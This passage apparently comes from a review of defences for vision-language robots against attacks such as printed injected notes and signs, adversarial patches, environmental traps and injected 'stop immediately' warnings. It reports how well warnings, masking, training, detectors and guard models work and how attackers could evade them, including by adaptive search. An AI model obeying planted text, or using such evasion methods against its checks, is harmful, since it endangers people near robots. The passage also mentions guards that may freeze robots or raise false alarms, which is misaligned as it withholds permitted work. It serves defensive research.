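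| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are reductions of 75% to 100%, measured on still photographs. The warning was least effective on GPT-4o, which still followed two of the notes every time when the command contained the full sorting rule. One of them, "CALIBRATION UPDATE: blue basket disabled", is a false statement, not an order, so a warning about instructions may not cover it. The warning could also fail against false labels like those on the rooftops in CHAI.

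Masking worked every time, but the notes were printed and always lay in the same place on the table. A navigating robot would also meet tilted, distant and handwritten text, and masking can only hide text that the software detects. It would not hide arrows or pictograms. A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would be even easier to evade. Burbano and colleagues show examples where signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English all made their driving system turn left.

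When a friendly greeting replaced the attack note, the models did their task as well under all three defences as without them. But the baskets differed by colour, so the task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues say that the defences could do harm where a robot has to read shelf labels or medicine packets, but they did not measure this.

A driving study gives some idea of how large that loss could be. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to obey 34 kinds of traffic sign in simulation, then hid which sign was on each plate while leaving the plates in place. Over 580 pairs of runs, compliance with the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The share of runs in which the planner both obeyed the sign and reached its destination fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The planner received the signs as data rather than reading them from images. It was also never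 trained with the signs' identities hidden, so the drop may be larger than it would be for a planner trained that way.

Walking robots use signs too. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that hiked 10.1 kilometres above Zermatt, mostly on its own. Its VLM interprets signs to avoid danger, which it could not do if the signs were masked.

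A robot could instead obey only signs from people it can authenticate. Burbano and colleagues, who tested no defence, argue that this works in a household with a few known members but not on a public street, where a driverless car has to respond to signs held up by road workers it cannot know in advance. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is much harder than finding text.

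### Training on known failures

Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of making the navigation systems in *NavTrust* more robust. Three of them change the system's training, and they tested these on ETPNav:

- **Data augmentation** mixes corrupted images and depth readings into the training data.
- **Distillation** trains a student model on corrupted inputs to match the decisions of a teacher that has already learned to cope with them.
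- **Adapters** are small added layers that learn to correct corrupted inputs while the rest of the network stays fixed.

The table gives ETPNav's performance retention scores, where 1 means no loss. Before any of this training, it scored 0.62 on corrupted depth.

| Training method | Corrupted images | Corrupted depth |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
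| The same, with more of the most harmful corruptions | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One corruption per episode, at higher strength | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Adapters gave the best result for depth and by far the worst for images. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor image result to a mismatch with the image encoder. Performance was also weaker in some conditions than the averages suggest. When depth readings were missing, ETPNav succeeded in 25% to 32% of episodes after the three kinds of per-episode augmentation, compared with 66% after distillation. The researchers say that adapters preserve performance on clean inputs, but they don't report the retrained systems' success rates on those inputs, so it is unclear whether retraining reduces them.

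The fourth method uses a language model to rewrite each instruction in a standard form before the robot starts, without changing the navigation system. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 raised the retention score for corrupted instructions by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. A prompted OpenAI o3 gave smaller gains of 0.03 to 0.20. The method protects only the operator's instructions, because the language model never receives the camera image and so cannot remove a command written on a wall.

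On the real wheeled robot, augmentation cut ETPNav's route from 50 steps to 42 with dim, noisy images and from 52 to 46 with lost frames. Both routes were still much longer than the 25 steps it needed in normal conditions. When the instruction was in a professional style, rewriting it shortened Uni-NaVid's route from 55 steps to 33 and let ETPNav reach the goal in 49 steps, which it had failed to reach without rewriting. Each condition has one step count, as in the attack-free tests.

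These results don't show whether training on discovered failures protects against new kinds of failure, because ETPNav was trained and tested on the same kinds of corruption. Even on these familiar corruptions, concentrating training on the most harmful ones raised the scores by only 0.01.

There is slightly more evidence for defences against patches. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adversarial training of the image encoder in OpenVLA, a robot-arm policy, lowered failure rates by 34.2% against the paper's own attack and by 21.5% against patches of random noise. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) trains a vision system to move and collect more views when a patch makes its predictions uncertain. The training patches did not come from any particular attack, and the system cut attack success by 95% across a range of attacks not used in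 training. A successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), also targets patches. Another viewpoint can expose a patch that works from only a few angles, but would not expose a false sign that is readable from every angle.

### Detecting attacks on a robot's position estimate

Malone and colleagues also studied how accurate an attack detector must be to make place recognition safer. They simulated a detector rather than building one, using random draws to flag a fixed share of attacked images and a fixed share of normal ones.

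The simulated robot could drive fast or slowly. In each zone of the route, attacks affected 10% of images at one speed and 70% at the other, but the robot was not told which speed was safer. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and kept the one with fewer alarms. It could also reject position estimates while it detected an attack. The table gives the range of average errors for three place-recognition systems.

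| Attacks detected | False alarms | Average error, office | Average error, campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0.60–1.35 m | 0.65–1.44 m |
| 50% | 50% | 0.57–1.40 m | 0.67–1.41 m |
| 60% | 40% | 0.44–1.02 m | 0.52–1.01 m |
| 75% | 25% | 0.25–0.69 m | 0.38–0.57 m |
| 95% | 5% | 0.16–0.49 m | 0.29–0.35 m |

A detector that catches 75% of attacks roughly halved the error. At that accuracy, the robot gets alarms on 30% of images at the safer speed and 60% at the other speed, so ten images at each are often enough to tell which is safer. With 50% detection and 50% false alarms, the robot gets alarms on half the images at either speed, so the alarms don't help it tell which is safer.

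Missed attacks still matter. Even the best detector left the largest errors almost unchanged, because a single missed attack can produce one.

The cost of false alarms depends on how common attacks are, and here they were very common. If 40% of images are attacked, two-thirds of the alarms from the 75% detector are genuine. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the share is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.75}{0.001 \times 0.75 + 0.999 \times 0.25} \approx 0.3\%.$$

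The robot would then distrust a quarter of its good images and restart its speed tests after about every 40 of them. The experiment had no attack-free routes, so it didn't measure this effect.

Speed in this experiment stands for anything a robot could change, such as its route or its sensors. Switching to another sensor might help against a misleading poster, although slowing down would not. In *NavTrust*, depth readings helped ETPNav when camera frames were lost, but noisy depth readings made VLFM fail. A second sensor therefore helps only if the robot can identify which sensor is reliable.

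### Checking an action before the robot takes it

Liu, Lei and colleagues built a guard for *EnvTrap* to stop robot arms from carrying out a usual action after someone has made it dangerous. The guard is a separate VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they trained on images paired with a proposed action, a label of "safe" or "hazardous" and a description of what would happen. If the guard predicts a hazard, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again.

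Each check takes about 0.16 to 0.17 seconds. The paper describes guard checks that run before irreversible actions begin, but also checks that run alongside the current action and block the next one. A check of the second kind would be too late if the robot had already pulled out the book under the vase.

The table shows results in simulation. New traps are layouts that the researchers kept out of the guard's training.

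| Policy | Traps triggered, no guard | Traps triggered, guard | New traps triggered, guard | Safe-scene success, no guard | Safe-scene success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 92.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| ACT | 84.3% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

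The guard lowered the trap-trigger rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points and the success rate in safe scenes by about 5. Without its special training, the same model was a less effective guard, with OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ triggering 25.7% of traps on average and succeeding in only 58.6% of safe scenes. A policy trained to act defensively, with no guard, did worse still, triggering 49.3% of traps and succeeding in 37.9% of safe scenes.

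On physical robots, the guard cut the trap-trigger rate from 82.4% to 19.5% and barely changed the success rate in safe scenes (59.0% without it and 58.3% with it). It was least effective for obstacles in the arm's path, the category most relevant to navigation, where guarded robots still caused harm in 35% to 50% of runs.

The new traps belonged to the same seven categories as the training traps, so they are a mild test of generalisation. The two hazards that GPT-5 proposed independently are a harder test. For these, the guard reduced harmful runs from 101 to 29 of 120, while successes in safe scenes fell from 76 to 67 of 120. The door hazard works the same way as traps in the training data, so only the drawer hazard is arguably new. The published results combine the two hazards.

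The researchers did not measure how often a guarded robot found a safe way to finish its task in a trap scene, so a guard that merely froze the robot would score just as well. They also reported guarded results for safe scenes and trap scenes, but not for odd, harmless scenes, where an overcautious guard would raise the most false alarms.

### When the attacker searches again

All these results could look worse if the attacker knew about the defence. Let $A_D$ be the robot with its defence switched on. Most tests find a scene $\mu^*$ that defeats the undefended robot, then measure how $A_D$ does in that same scene. An adaptive attacker searches against $A_D$ directly. Because that search may also return $\mu^*$, a complete one can never do worse for the attacker:

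$$\min_{\mu \in M} Q(A_D, E_\mu) \;\le\; Q(A_D, E_{\mu^*}).$$

*Embodied Active Defense* lists weakness against adaptive attacks among the problems of earlier defences.

None of the five studies with detailed results above ran such a search. Zhang and Chen used corruptions that did not change in response to the defence, as did Jiang and colleagues. Samarakoon and colleagues reused the same 20 notes, and Malone and colleagues fixed their detectors' accuracy in advance, regardless of what the attacker did. Liu, Lei and colleagues froze their guard before the final test, and GPT-5 proposed hazards without access to the guard's decisions. This makes the test fair to the guard but does not imitate an attacker who studies it. The Samarakoon and Jiang papers both leave adaptive attacks to future work.

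OpenVLA still triggered 10% of traps with its guard, and a second search could find more that get past it. If each new arrangement independently has a 10% chance of getting past the guard, an attacker who tries 20 in a simulator has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works and could then rebuild it in a real room.

An attacker can also exploit a robot's caution. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes attacks that add short safety warnings, such as "stop immediately", to a robot's audio input. Printed warnings could work in the same way. Any instruction that made the model ignore the false warnings also made it ignore real ones. Some defences prevented complete stops, but the robots then repeatedly acknowledged the warnings, raised false alerts or waited instead of doing their work.
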